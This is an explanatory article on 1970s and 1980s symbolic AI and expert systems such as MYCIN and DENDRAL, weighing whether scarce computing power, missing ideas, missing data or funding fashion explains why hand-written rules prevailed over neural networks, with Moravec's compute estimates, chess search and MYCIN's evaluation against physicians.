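# Expert systems and symbolic AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and how far expensive computing explains them

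## Expert systems, neural networks and four explanations for what won

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) whose programs use explicit symbols and rules written by people. Most AI researchers worked this way in the 1970s and 1980s. Their best-known products were expert systems, which apply rules from human specialists to one narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking an order for a computer. Companies sold special machines to run these programs, and governments in Japan, the United States and Europe spent heavily on the field. Few researchers worked on neural networks, which learn from examples.

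Neural networks now underlie nearly every AI system the public has heard of, so the earlier preference for hand-written rules needs explaining. The usual explanation is that computing was too expensive for learning. Others are that nobody yet knew how to make learning work, that there were too few examples to learn from, or that funders and academic fashion determined which approach won.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

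An expert system has two main parts. A knowledge base holds the rules, and an inference engine decides which rules apply and draws conclusions from them. A toy system for naming animals needs only three rules:

- Rule 1: if the animal has hair, then it is a mammal.
- Rule 2: if the animal is a mammal and chews the cud, then it is an ungulate (a hoofed animal).
- Rule 3: if the animal is an ungulate with a long neck and dark spots, then it is a giraffe.

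A user types in four facts: hair, chews the cud, long neck, dark spots. The engine compares these facts with the conditions of each rule. Rule 3 cannot apply yet, because "ungulate" is not among the facts. Rule 1 can, so the engine adds "mammal" to the list. Rule 2 then applies and adds "ungulate", which allows Rule 3 to apply, and the program prints "giraffe". The engine connects hair to giraffes by chaining the three rules, since no single rule links them directly.

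Programmers call this forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward, starting from a goal such as determining whether an animal is a giraffe. That depends on whether the animal is an ungulate, which depends in turn on whether it is a mammal, so the engine asks the user whether it has hair. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, worked mainly backward, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of its team.

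Because the engine records each rule it uses, the program can also explain its answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this worked in MYCIN. When the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules or the physician's own replies that had established a fact.

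The toy system fails on animals its rules don't cover. A dolphin has no visible hair, for example, so the system cannot get past Rule 1 until somebody notices and adds a rule about giving milk. Getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules is called knowledge engineering, and the historian Thomas Haigh describes the routine in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The engineer interviews the specialist, drafts rules, runs them on test cases, traces each mistake back through the chain of rules and returns to the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Even on that optimistic view, the expense was people's time. The MYCIN team wrote their program in Lisp, which many then thought too slow for serious applications,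 because saving days of programming mattered more to them than saving seconds of running time.

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write rules for it. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. To name an animal, the network takes in a 1 or a 0 for each feature (hair, cud, long neck), multiplies these by the weights, sums the results, and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer of units, ending with a score for each species. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. Training compares the scores for a known animal with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a network of several layers, this requires backpropagation, which works backward from the output to find how each weight should change. Each change is small, and as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom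 caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, accuracy comes from repeating the process over thousands or millions of examples. The trained network may name giraffes reliably, but it contains no giraffe rule that someone could print out.

Neural networks are one kind of statistical learner. Statistical learners estimate their parameters or rules from recorded cases, and some of them need very little arithmetic.

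### Compute and the years 1965 to 1990

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses. The usual measure of computer speed in this period was MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Suppose a small network has 10,000 weights and trains on 10,000 examples, going through the full set a hundred times. Training would use a weight ten billion times, and would take roughly three times as many operations including the backward pass and the weight adjustments. A 1-MIPS machine would need at least eight hours to do this, but only a fraction of a second to run the three giraffe rules.

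Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, while compute per program is the computing power that one AI program could use. If a laboratory spends its savings from cheaper computing on more machines for more people, price-performance can improve for years while compute per program stays the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that roughly this happened in AI between 1960 and 1990.

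Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from instrument readings, in the mid-1960s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simplest neural networks, and interest in networks declined. MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s, and "knowledge engineering" came into general use as a term around 1975. By the early 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation was using the expert system XCON to configure orders for its computers. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. At about the same time Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the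 paper that popularised backpropagation. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving vehicle, and by 1990 the market for expert systems was collapsing.

### The case for compute

In its strongest form, the compute explanation is that human effort and machine optimisation are substitutes. Any program that copes with the real world has to absorb a few common regularities and a great many rarer ones, which cover cases like dolphins and hairless dogs. People can find these regularities and write them as rules, or a machine can find them by adjusting weights to fit examples. When computing is very expensive, it makes sense to hire people, and when it becomes cheap enough, it makes sense to use machines instead. On this view, expert systems were the right purchase in 1980 but the wrong one later. The change could have happened without symbolic researchers having made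 a mistake or anyone changing their mind about the nature of intelligence.

That argument is about prices, so it can take the form of a sum. For any method that reaches a given standard of performance,

cost = (w × H) + (p × N) + D

where w is the hourly wage, H the hours of hand work, p the price of an operation, N the number of operations, and D the price of the examples. An expert system has a large H and a small N. A learner has a small H, a large N, and usually a D that somebody must pay.

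Some invented round numbers show how the choice can flip. Let the wage be $50 an hour. The hand-built system takes 4,000 hours and a thousand billion operations. The learned system takes 400 hours, a million billion operations, and $50,000 worth of examples. The totals depend on the price of compute:

| Price of a billion operations | Hand-built system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $201,000 | $1,070,000 |
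| $0.10 | $200,100 | $170,000 |
| $0.01 | $200,010 | $80,000 |

The two methods cost the same when a billion operations cost about 13 cents, and the learner is cheaper below that price. The cost of the hand-built system hardly changes with the price of computing, because nearly all of it is wages. At the top of the table, time is an obstacle as well as money, since a million billion operations would occupy a 1-MIPS machine for about 32 years.

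Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on prices. Sun argues that every computational model simplifies the world, and explicit reasoning makes up for what the simplification leaves out. A traffic light reduces a junction to three colours, and the driver reasons from the colour. When processors were slow and memory was small, computers couldn't handle a rich model of the junction, so AI had to use crude symbolic models and rely heavily on explicit reasoning. As machines grew more powerful, programs could hold richer models and needed less of it.

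Sun's article makes a conceptual argument and measures no cases. Scarce computing explains why a program of 1975 had to be simple, but not why the simple program was so often a set of hand-written rules. A formula with a dozen weights estimated from patient records is also simple, and it runs on almost any machine. Sun also counts the difficulty of collecting large datasets among the constraints of the time, which is one of the rival explanations.

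Hinton's 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list what he thought was really wrong with backpropagation in 1986, including that computers were "millions of times too slow". In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had said thousands. Estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand are rough impressions, and they depend on what one thinks the network should have been able to do. The slides also list datasets thousands of times too small, badly chosen starting weights, and the wrong function inside the units.

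### Three rivals

John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needs a great deal of computation to equal a person, its designers have not understood the task. McCarthy was talking about AI in general. A narrower claim about the 1980s is that the ideas for learning were missing, and cheaper computing could not have supplied them. Two of Hinton's four causes, the starting weights and the function inside the units, fit this claim well. Correcting them takes hardly any extra arithmetic, so somebody could have tried the corrections in 1986.

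This explanation is stronger for the 1970s than for later years. MIT Technology Review remarks that the key ideas of deep learning (training networks with many layers) are old, with backpropagation in print by 1986. According to Hinton's slides, several people had invented backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. If the central idea was public in 1986 and neural networks became dominant only in the 2010s, then either the smaller ideas still missing mattered a lot or the delay had another cause.

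The field may have been waiting for data. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes a "knowledge engineering bottleneck" in expert systems. Specialists and engineers could work together for years, and the resulting systems became brittle as they grew. In its account, learning from data took over as databases matured, the internet appeared and records of transactions and observations accumulated. In the invented example, suppose D is $250,000 because clerks must collect and label each training example. The learned system then costs $270,000 even when compute is free, so no fall in the price of computing can make it the cheaper choice.

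The last rival explanation does not assume that anyone was minimising a cost. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM describes the boom of the 1980s as a government-funded bubble around expert systems, and it shows how narrowly AI was taught. Seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford. Patrick Winston's, the most widely adopted, never mentioned connectionism, the research tradition that builds AI from neural networks. Elaine Rich's, from 1983, dismissed it in two sentences. A student who learned AI from these books would not have rejected neural networks as too expensive, because the books did not present them as an option.

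Papert (1988) told the story as a fairy tale in which neural networks are Snow White, symbolic AI is the artificial sister, and "all the rewards of the kingdom" go to the sister's descendants, expert systems above all. Papert was an interested party. He had co-written the book that many blamed for ending neural network research, and he conceded that people had taken it to prove more than it did. Olazaran (1993) studied the same controversies as a sociologist and cautioned that calling a scientific judgment social does not make it wrong. Researchers may have followed fashion and still backed the method that worked better on the machines they had.

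### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations overlap, but they lead one to expect different things of the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Learners win first on small problems, and an old learning method starts to work when it gets a faster machine | A cheap learner matches the experts on a machine of the 1970s, and people go on writing rules |
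| Missing ideas | Progress follows a new technique, on hardware that already existed | An old technique succeeds, unaltered, once it has more compute or data |
| Missing data | Learners win wherever records already exist, even on slow machines | Good records lie unused, or learners fail in spite of them |
| Funders and fashion | Choices differ between countries and agencies that could buy the same machines, and change when the money does | Funders with different tastes arrive at the same method |

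Some evidence fits two of the explanations at once. Cheap machines make it practical to record and store data, so a shortage of examples may be an indirect result of a shortage of compute. Ideas depend on compute too, since people find out which starting weights work by trying them, and a researcher whose every trial takes a night will try fewer. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes the success of early image-recognition networks on weak computers to their working on a small window of perhaps 100 pixels at a time, which cut the number of weights and so the calculation. This fits the compute explanation, which predicts that learning would succeed where it needed little arithmetic, but it also fits the ideas explanation, because someone had to think of using a small window.

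## How much computing power AI programs had, 1960 to 1990

Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s, later estimated how much computing power AI programs had. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he concluded that a single AI program had close to 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) available throughout 1960 to 1990, although computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. Laboratories kept buying roughly the same speed at ever lower prices.

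| Period | Typical machine in an AI laboratory | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Different things determined how much computing power AI researchers had in each decade. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government was willing to pay for AI in case it succeeded, and laboratories could afford very large machines. Military support fell sharply with the end of the Vietnam war, and for most of the 1970s researchers made do with ageing PDP-10s. Stanford got a faster machine, a 1.5-MIPS KL-10, only as a gift from the manufacturer. Money was a little easier in the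 early 1980s, but more groups were competing for it, and soon individual researchers had their own workstations. Faster machines existed throughout, but AI researchers rarely got to use them. Weapons laboratories, for example, kept replacing their supercomputers with newer ones, according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later essay by Moravec.

The prices are rough. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put a new PDP-10 at about half a million dollars, but Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled machines costing a million dollars. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a caption to a later version of his chart, gives the 1960 price as "the equivalent of millions of dollars", so some of the early prices may be adjusted for inflation. The growth figures don't quite match the prices either. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that computing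 power doubled every two years until 1980 and every eighteen months in the 1980s, or about a hundred-thousandfold over the thirty years, while the table implies growth nearer ten-thousandfold. On either figure, almost none of the gain reached individual programs.

MIPS is also a crude unit. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, since one machine's instruction may do the work of several on another. Moravec replied that for recent machines the various benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two.

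The problem is bigger for the older machines, because laboratories shared them. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that time-sharing left each user of a PDP-10 with about a tenth of its power. Writing in a high-level language made programs another ten times slower, and running them through an interpreter, as Lisp users often did, could slow them tenfold again. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a private Sun-3 may therefore have gained roughly ten times the usable power, though the chart shows no change. Adjusting for this would make Moravec's flat line rise gently, but still far less than the computing power a dollar could buy.

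Technology and price limited how much computing power AI programs had, but the amount failed to grow because of how the field spent its money. In the late 1970s the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 and cost around $10 million, so even a laboratory willing to spend that much could not have gone far beyond 100 MIPS. By 1990 a million dollars, the price of one machine in the 1970s, would have bought a thousand personal computers with 1,000 MIPS between them. The small network in the earlier example, which needed a working day to train at 1 MIPS, could in principle have trained on them in half a minute. High prices therefore only partly explain why AI programs were small in the late 1980s, because researchers had chosen many cheap machines over a few fast ones.

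The shortage of computing power limited symbolic programs too. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, too long to be practical.

### The dispute of 1976

Moravec blamed the long stall in computing power mainly on necessity, but also on habit and on a "lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been fast enough. The best-known defender of that opinion was John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford. Their disagreement is on record from May 1976, when Moravec wrote his essay on raw power.

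In the essay, Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each picture, or 10,000 operations on whole pictures every second. A PDP-10 running tightly written code needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow, or about 100,000 times too slow if a clever program could skip most of the work.

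He thought this gap was distorting the whole field. People had to search for efficient methods "even where there is no evidence that they exist", when a faster machine would have let them try inefficient ones and improve those that worked. He compared the problem to flight, where a steam-powered aeroplane is very hard to design but a roof shingle will fly with enough power. Engineers, he argued, learn about lift and turbulence fastest once they have a bad aeroplane in the air. He also accused his colleagues of avoiding the subject, partly because they feared that funders would think AI impractical and partly from a snobbish wish for AI to resemble theoretical physics.

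McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is in a computer file dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He already believed, as he said again in 2007, that existing computers needed only good enough programs to reach human-level intelligence, and he thought they might manage human-level vision too. Yet he conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence" might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. These views are compatible, because faster machines could speed up the research even if the resulting programs did not need them.

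Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only lacked the computing power to run. McCarthy called this "simply false". He argued that if a known method needed only more power, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's own estimate, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take about nine hours.

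The argument is strong because a slow computer delays a correct program without making it incorrect, so the absence of even a slow demonstration suggests that nobody knew what to compute. But it doesn't address Moravec's other claim, that researchers discover what to compute by trying things. At two days a picture, a vision researcher with exclusive use of a PDP-10 would get fewer than 200 trials a year, and researchers at Stanford had to share their machines.

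Moravec's forecast was much less accurate than his diagnosis. He expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS on a workstation still cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s. Moravec recalled that McCarthy was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy's position included no date, so it can't be proved wrong in the same way.

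### Median power or maximum power

In 1998 Moravec argued that the best programs at 1 MIPS were those that people had crafted by hand to get the most out of the data. At around 100 MIPS, he argued, programs had so many adjustable parameters that learning set them better than overworked programmers could. One of his examples was software for reading printed text. Good programs of this kind appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and used detectors that people had designed to find parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

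The compute explanation predicts this shift in spending from wages to machine time. Hanson asked whose computing power mattered. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the fastest computer any AI researcher had, Moravec needed evidence of how fast that computer was, which a chart of typical machines doesn't provide.

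Moravec answered that apart from chess and a few other favoured areas, nobody in AI had supercomputer power, so the maximum and median computing power were close together. Special parallel hardware hadn't changed this. His own robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS on the Connection Machine, compared with 20 on the workstation on his desk. He added that all the money the field had ever spent on computers would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of million-dollar machines in several laboratories.

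Moravec did consider concentrating computing power at fewer sites. Confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. He guessed that the political damage would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that this would still be worthwhile by Moravec's logic, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would leave each with ten times as much.

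When pressed, Moravec set out a simple model. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The ordinary workstation then becomes fast enough in year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and doubles the computing of the others, the date moves to year 19. Even ten researchers with a $10-million machine each would have to wait until year 14. Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary mistakes in that time, because he thought discovery depends partly on luck and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

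The model assumes that computing power grows at the pace of the late 1990s. In the 1960s and 1970s it doubled only every two years, so a hundredfold concentration would have been worth about thirteen years of hardware progress. Pooling would therefore have gained more in the period when AI laboratories were spreading their money over more and more small machines. Hanson's final comment was that the model lacked a production function, an equation for how many successful trials a given mix of people and machines yields. Without one, he observed, the sensible plan might be to stop research and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

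Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all advanced with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects for that reason, preferring problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had. If they were right, faster machines would have done little for those problems, and Moravec had drawn his correlation between computing power and progress from the fields most likely to show one.

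Moravec argued that Newell and Simon, the pioneers of programs that imitate human problem solving, had joined McCarthy in a "giant mistake", the belief that one could get full intelligence by skimming off "the conscious surface of human thought". Most human skill is unconscious, he said, and reproducing it takes trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec maintained that computing power was the "pacing factor" for the time being, but he also wrote that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. This was a substantial concession to the view that a lack of data held AI back.

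### DENDRAL: rules in place of search

The researchers Hanson had in mind could point to DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, where one can count how much computing a set of rules saved. Its instrument readings were mainly mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample's molecules with a beam of electrons and records how much of each fragment it finds, sorted by weight. A chemist then tries to work out what molecule would break up that way.

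*DENDRAL* (Sutherland, 1967), an early description of the program, explains how it generated every isomer of a formula, meaning every molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement, and struck out the chemically impossible ones. This works for small molecules, but the number of isomers grows quickly with size. For amines, which are compounds built around a nitrogen atom, a formula with three carbon atoms has 4 isomers and one with twenty has 14,715,813. Around that size each additional carbon multiplies the number by about 2.6, so a computer a hundred thousand times faster would extend an exhaustive search by only a dozen carbons.

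*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, by Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, describes how the program applied chemists' rules before generating any molecules. It began with 31 possible arrangements of the atoms immediately around the nitrogen and eliminated those that needed more carbon atoms than the formula contained. Amines also tend to split at a particular bond near the nitrogen, so each arrangement implies fragments of certain weights. The program dropped an arrangement if the spectrum had no strong enough peaks at those weights. It then counted the complete molecules that were still possible.

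For one compound, tri-n-hexylamine, which has eighteen carbons, the count went as follows:

| Information used | Candidate molecules |
|---|---|
| Chemical formula alone | 2,156,010 |
| Formula, mass spectrum and rules | 240 |
| The same, with data from a second instrument | 1 |

The last candidate was the right one. The second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, showed among other things how many groups of one carbon and three hydrogens the molecule contained. Buchs and colleagues tested the program on 91 amine spectra, adding magnetic resonance data for 37 of them, and its final list always included the correct structure. It processed all 91 in less than half an hour on an IBM 360/67, a 1960s mainframe.

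The team had first tried a more general design, and its failure impressed them as much as their later success. One part of the program proposed molecules, and another predicted each one's spectrum from a general theory of how molecules fragment. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg reported that the program proposed too many molecules and that predicting all their spectra took too much computing. Applying the general theory earlier, to half-built molecules, also took too much. They succeeded with narrow rules about particular families of molecules, applied directly to the data. For amines, they estimated that these rules ran up to 30,000 times faster than the general method.

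The factor of 30,000 is the designers' own estimate and an upper limit. Even so, it equals about fifteen doublings of hardware speed, which would have taken some thirty years at the pace of the time. In the terms of the cost formula, the team had increased H, the hours of expert work, to make N, the number of operations, far smaller. With AI programs limited to about 1 MIPS, it is hard to see how they could have made a better trade.

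Feigenbaum drew a general lesson from such results. As early as 1968 he had proposed, as something like a law of nature, that a problem solver becomes more powerful as it uses more information specific to its task and weaker as it becomes more general. A later version, which he called the knowledge principle, was that a program performs well because of what it knows about its subject, and that its method of search or inference matters much less. This principle led directly to the approach behind expert systems, which was to keep the inference engine simple and put the effort into the rules.

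DENDRAL supports this for problems where experts can state what they know. Chemists had a partial theory of how amines break up and could put it into words, and each rule removed thousands of candidates. On families of compounds for which the team had written no special rules, which made up most of chemistry, the program performed "as a novice, or worse". The result also does not carry over easily to Moravec's problem, vision, because nobody can say how they recognise a chair, so programmers had no experts to interview for rules.

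### Chess, the exception

Chess programs did get fast machines, because computer companies liked the publicity. Moravec notes that IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel had all sponsored them at some point since 1960. Some of the supercomputers that played in tournaments were new machines that the manufacturer was testing before shipping them to a weapons laboratory. Chess therefore shows what one branch of AI did when it was not limited to 1 MIPS.

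A chess program examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, then scores the positions at the end. One move by one side is called a ply. With about forty legal moves in a typical position, looking six ply ahead leads to some four billion positions. A technique called alpha-beta reduces this number without changing the result. Once the program finds a reply that shows a move is worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move. According to *A short history of computer chess*, this leaves roughly the square root of the original number, or about 64,000 positions.

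Many early chess programs reduced the number of positions further by searching selectively. They used rules about good chess to pick a few plausible moves and ignored the rest, as strong players seem to do. DENDRAL used the same approach, but it worked less well in chess. If the rules discarded the crucial move, searching deeper could not recover it. Chess programs barely improved against human players between 1968 and 1973. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their program to examine every legal move to a fixed depth, a method called full-width search. In 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against experienced human players, running on a machine that Moravec estimated was about twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs.

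Chess programs that used full-width search played better on faster computers, but each extra ply required about five times the speed, even with alpha-beta pruning. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, decided not to wait for faster supercomputers. He and a colleague built a chess machine, Belle, from about $20,000 worth of chips. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle searched 200 positions a second when it was only software and about 160,000 by 1981.

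In the late 1970s Thompson used Belle to measure how much searching deeper improved play. He played the program against an otherwise identical copy that looked one ply further ahead. In twenty-game matches, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. Those scores correspond to gaps of roughly 240 and 170 points on the chess rating scale. He then ran twenty-game matches between versions looking four to nine ply ahead. As a rule of thumb, searching one ply deeper added up to 250 rating points and doubling the speed added about 100, with smaller gains for programs already rated above 2,000, the level of a strong club player.

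It is uncertain whether the gains tapered off. A rating difference estimated from twenty games can easily be off by about 80 points, and Thompson stopped at nine ply because deeper searches took too long. He later recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 ply ahead would be world class. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came close to his rough estimate, searching about 14 ply ahead on average and examining 200 million positions a second.

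Moravec attributes the progress of chess programs to "a handful of good ideas", libraries of openings and endings and careful scoring of positions, as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. When Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon removed most of the chess knowledge from their program HiTech, the weaker copy's gains from speed followed a very different curve. Knowledge of how to score a position remained useful as machines got faster, but programmers gave up trying to use knowledge to decide which moves to examine.

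McCarthy was unimpressed by chess programs whose strength came from calculation, and he compared their tournaments to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. This is a reasonable complaint about the science, but the people who wanted a program that won at chess had tried both approaches.

Even with fast machines, the chess programmers did not turn to learning. Deep Blue's team tuned the program's scoring by hand with help from grandmasters. The best-known learning program for a board game was the checkers player that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote in the late 1950s. It adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula, and by Moravec's account it beat the Connecticut champion, Robert Nealey. It ran on an IBM 704, a machine with a speed of less than 1 MIPS.

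## Medical and crop diagnosis by rules and by statistics

Samuel's checkers program shows that some kinds of learning were possible on small machines. Diagnosis is a better test of how much that mattered, because in the 1970s some researchers built diagnostic programs from experts' rules and others built them from recorded cases, both on the ordinary computers of the time. The task also suits a comparison because a program takes a short list of findings and returns one or a few names from a fixed list.

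### How MYCIN worked through a case

MYCIN advised on blood infections and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Patients can die before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the physician must choose drugs on incomplete evidence. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes one of the program's rules, RULE036. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (one of the two groups into which a staining test divides most bacteria), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

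MYCIN chains backward from the goal of finding the organisms that need treatment, so the identity of each organism becomes a subgoal. For each fact it may need, the program keeps a list of the rules that draw conclusions about it. RULE036 is on the list for identity, and MYCIN checks its conditions in order. It looks for rules that could establish the Gram stain, and if they fail, it asks the physician. It does the same for the organism's shape and for whether it grows without oxygen. If the physician doesn't know and no rule helps, MYCIN skips RULE036 and tries the next rule on the list.

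MYCIN differs from the giraffe example in two ways. First, before working through a rule, it checks whether any of the rule's conditions is already known to be false. If the organism is known to be round, for example, it drops RULE036 without asking about oxygen. Second, it normally tries all the relevant rules instead of stopping at the first that succeeds, because several weak clues may add up. The program grew to about 500 rules and asked 50 or 60 questions in a typical consultation.

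To add up clues, MYCIN used certainty factors, numbers from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The 0.6 in RULE036 expresses how much more strongly a physician should believe in bacteroides after learning the three findings. Suppose the Gram stain and the shape are certain, but the physician is only fairly sure, at 0.8, that the organism is anaerobic. The calculation then runs as follows:

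- RULE036 is only as certain as its weakest condition, so MYCIN multiplies 0.8 by 0.6 and gets 0.48 in favour of bacteroides.
- Another rule supports bacteroides at 0.40. MYCIN applies this to the doubt that remains: 0.48 + 0.40 × (1 - 0.48) = 0.69.
- A rule then counts against bacteroides at -0.30. When the signs differ, MYCIN adds the two numbers and divides by 1 minus the smaller of them, ignoring its sign: (0.69 - 0.30) / (1 - 0.30) = 0.55.

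MYCIN treats a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or below as unknown. At the end it ranks the candidate organisms, cuts the list at the largest gap in those scores, and looks for drugs that cover every organism above the gap.

The team replaced MYCIN's original formula for conflicting evidence, which totalled the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one from the other. Under that formula, eight or nine favourable rules could push the total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then bring it down to 0.199, just below the threshold. The new formula gives 0.99 here. The team did not fix another weakness. The arithmetic treats every rule as separate evidence, so ten rules at 0.1 combine to 0.65 even if all ten restate one finding in different words. The physicians who wrote the rules had to watch for overlaps themselves.

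*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the system, reprints a February 1976 argument about certainty factors. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, was using many tiny factors of 0.05 to 0.2, which mattered only in combination. William Clancey did not see how evidence could be too weak to count as known and still be evidence. Jan Aikins feared that specialists on the East Coast would reject the numbers if they acquired exact meanings, and that getting them right would take time away from adding medical knowledge.

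In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules affected its advice. They rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten cases of meningitis. With steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. When only 0, 0.5 and 1 were allowed, the list changed in nine cases but the drugs in only three. One drug often covers many organisms, so some errors in the list did not change the drugs. MYCIN's advice evidently depended far more on which findings its rules connected than on the arithmetic that combined them.

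### MYCIN against the physicians

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded trial of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association. An edited version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gives the full scores.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. The researchers gave written summaries of the cases to MYCIN and to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. All of the human participants could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged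 all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer program had produced some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
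| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers, taken together, were statistically significant, partly because the student scored poorly. The study also used only ten cases, a limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledged and attributed to the work of rating 100 prescriptions. It is safe to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as good specialists who worked from the same written summaries.

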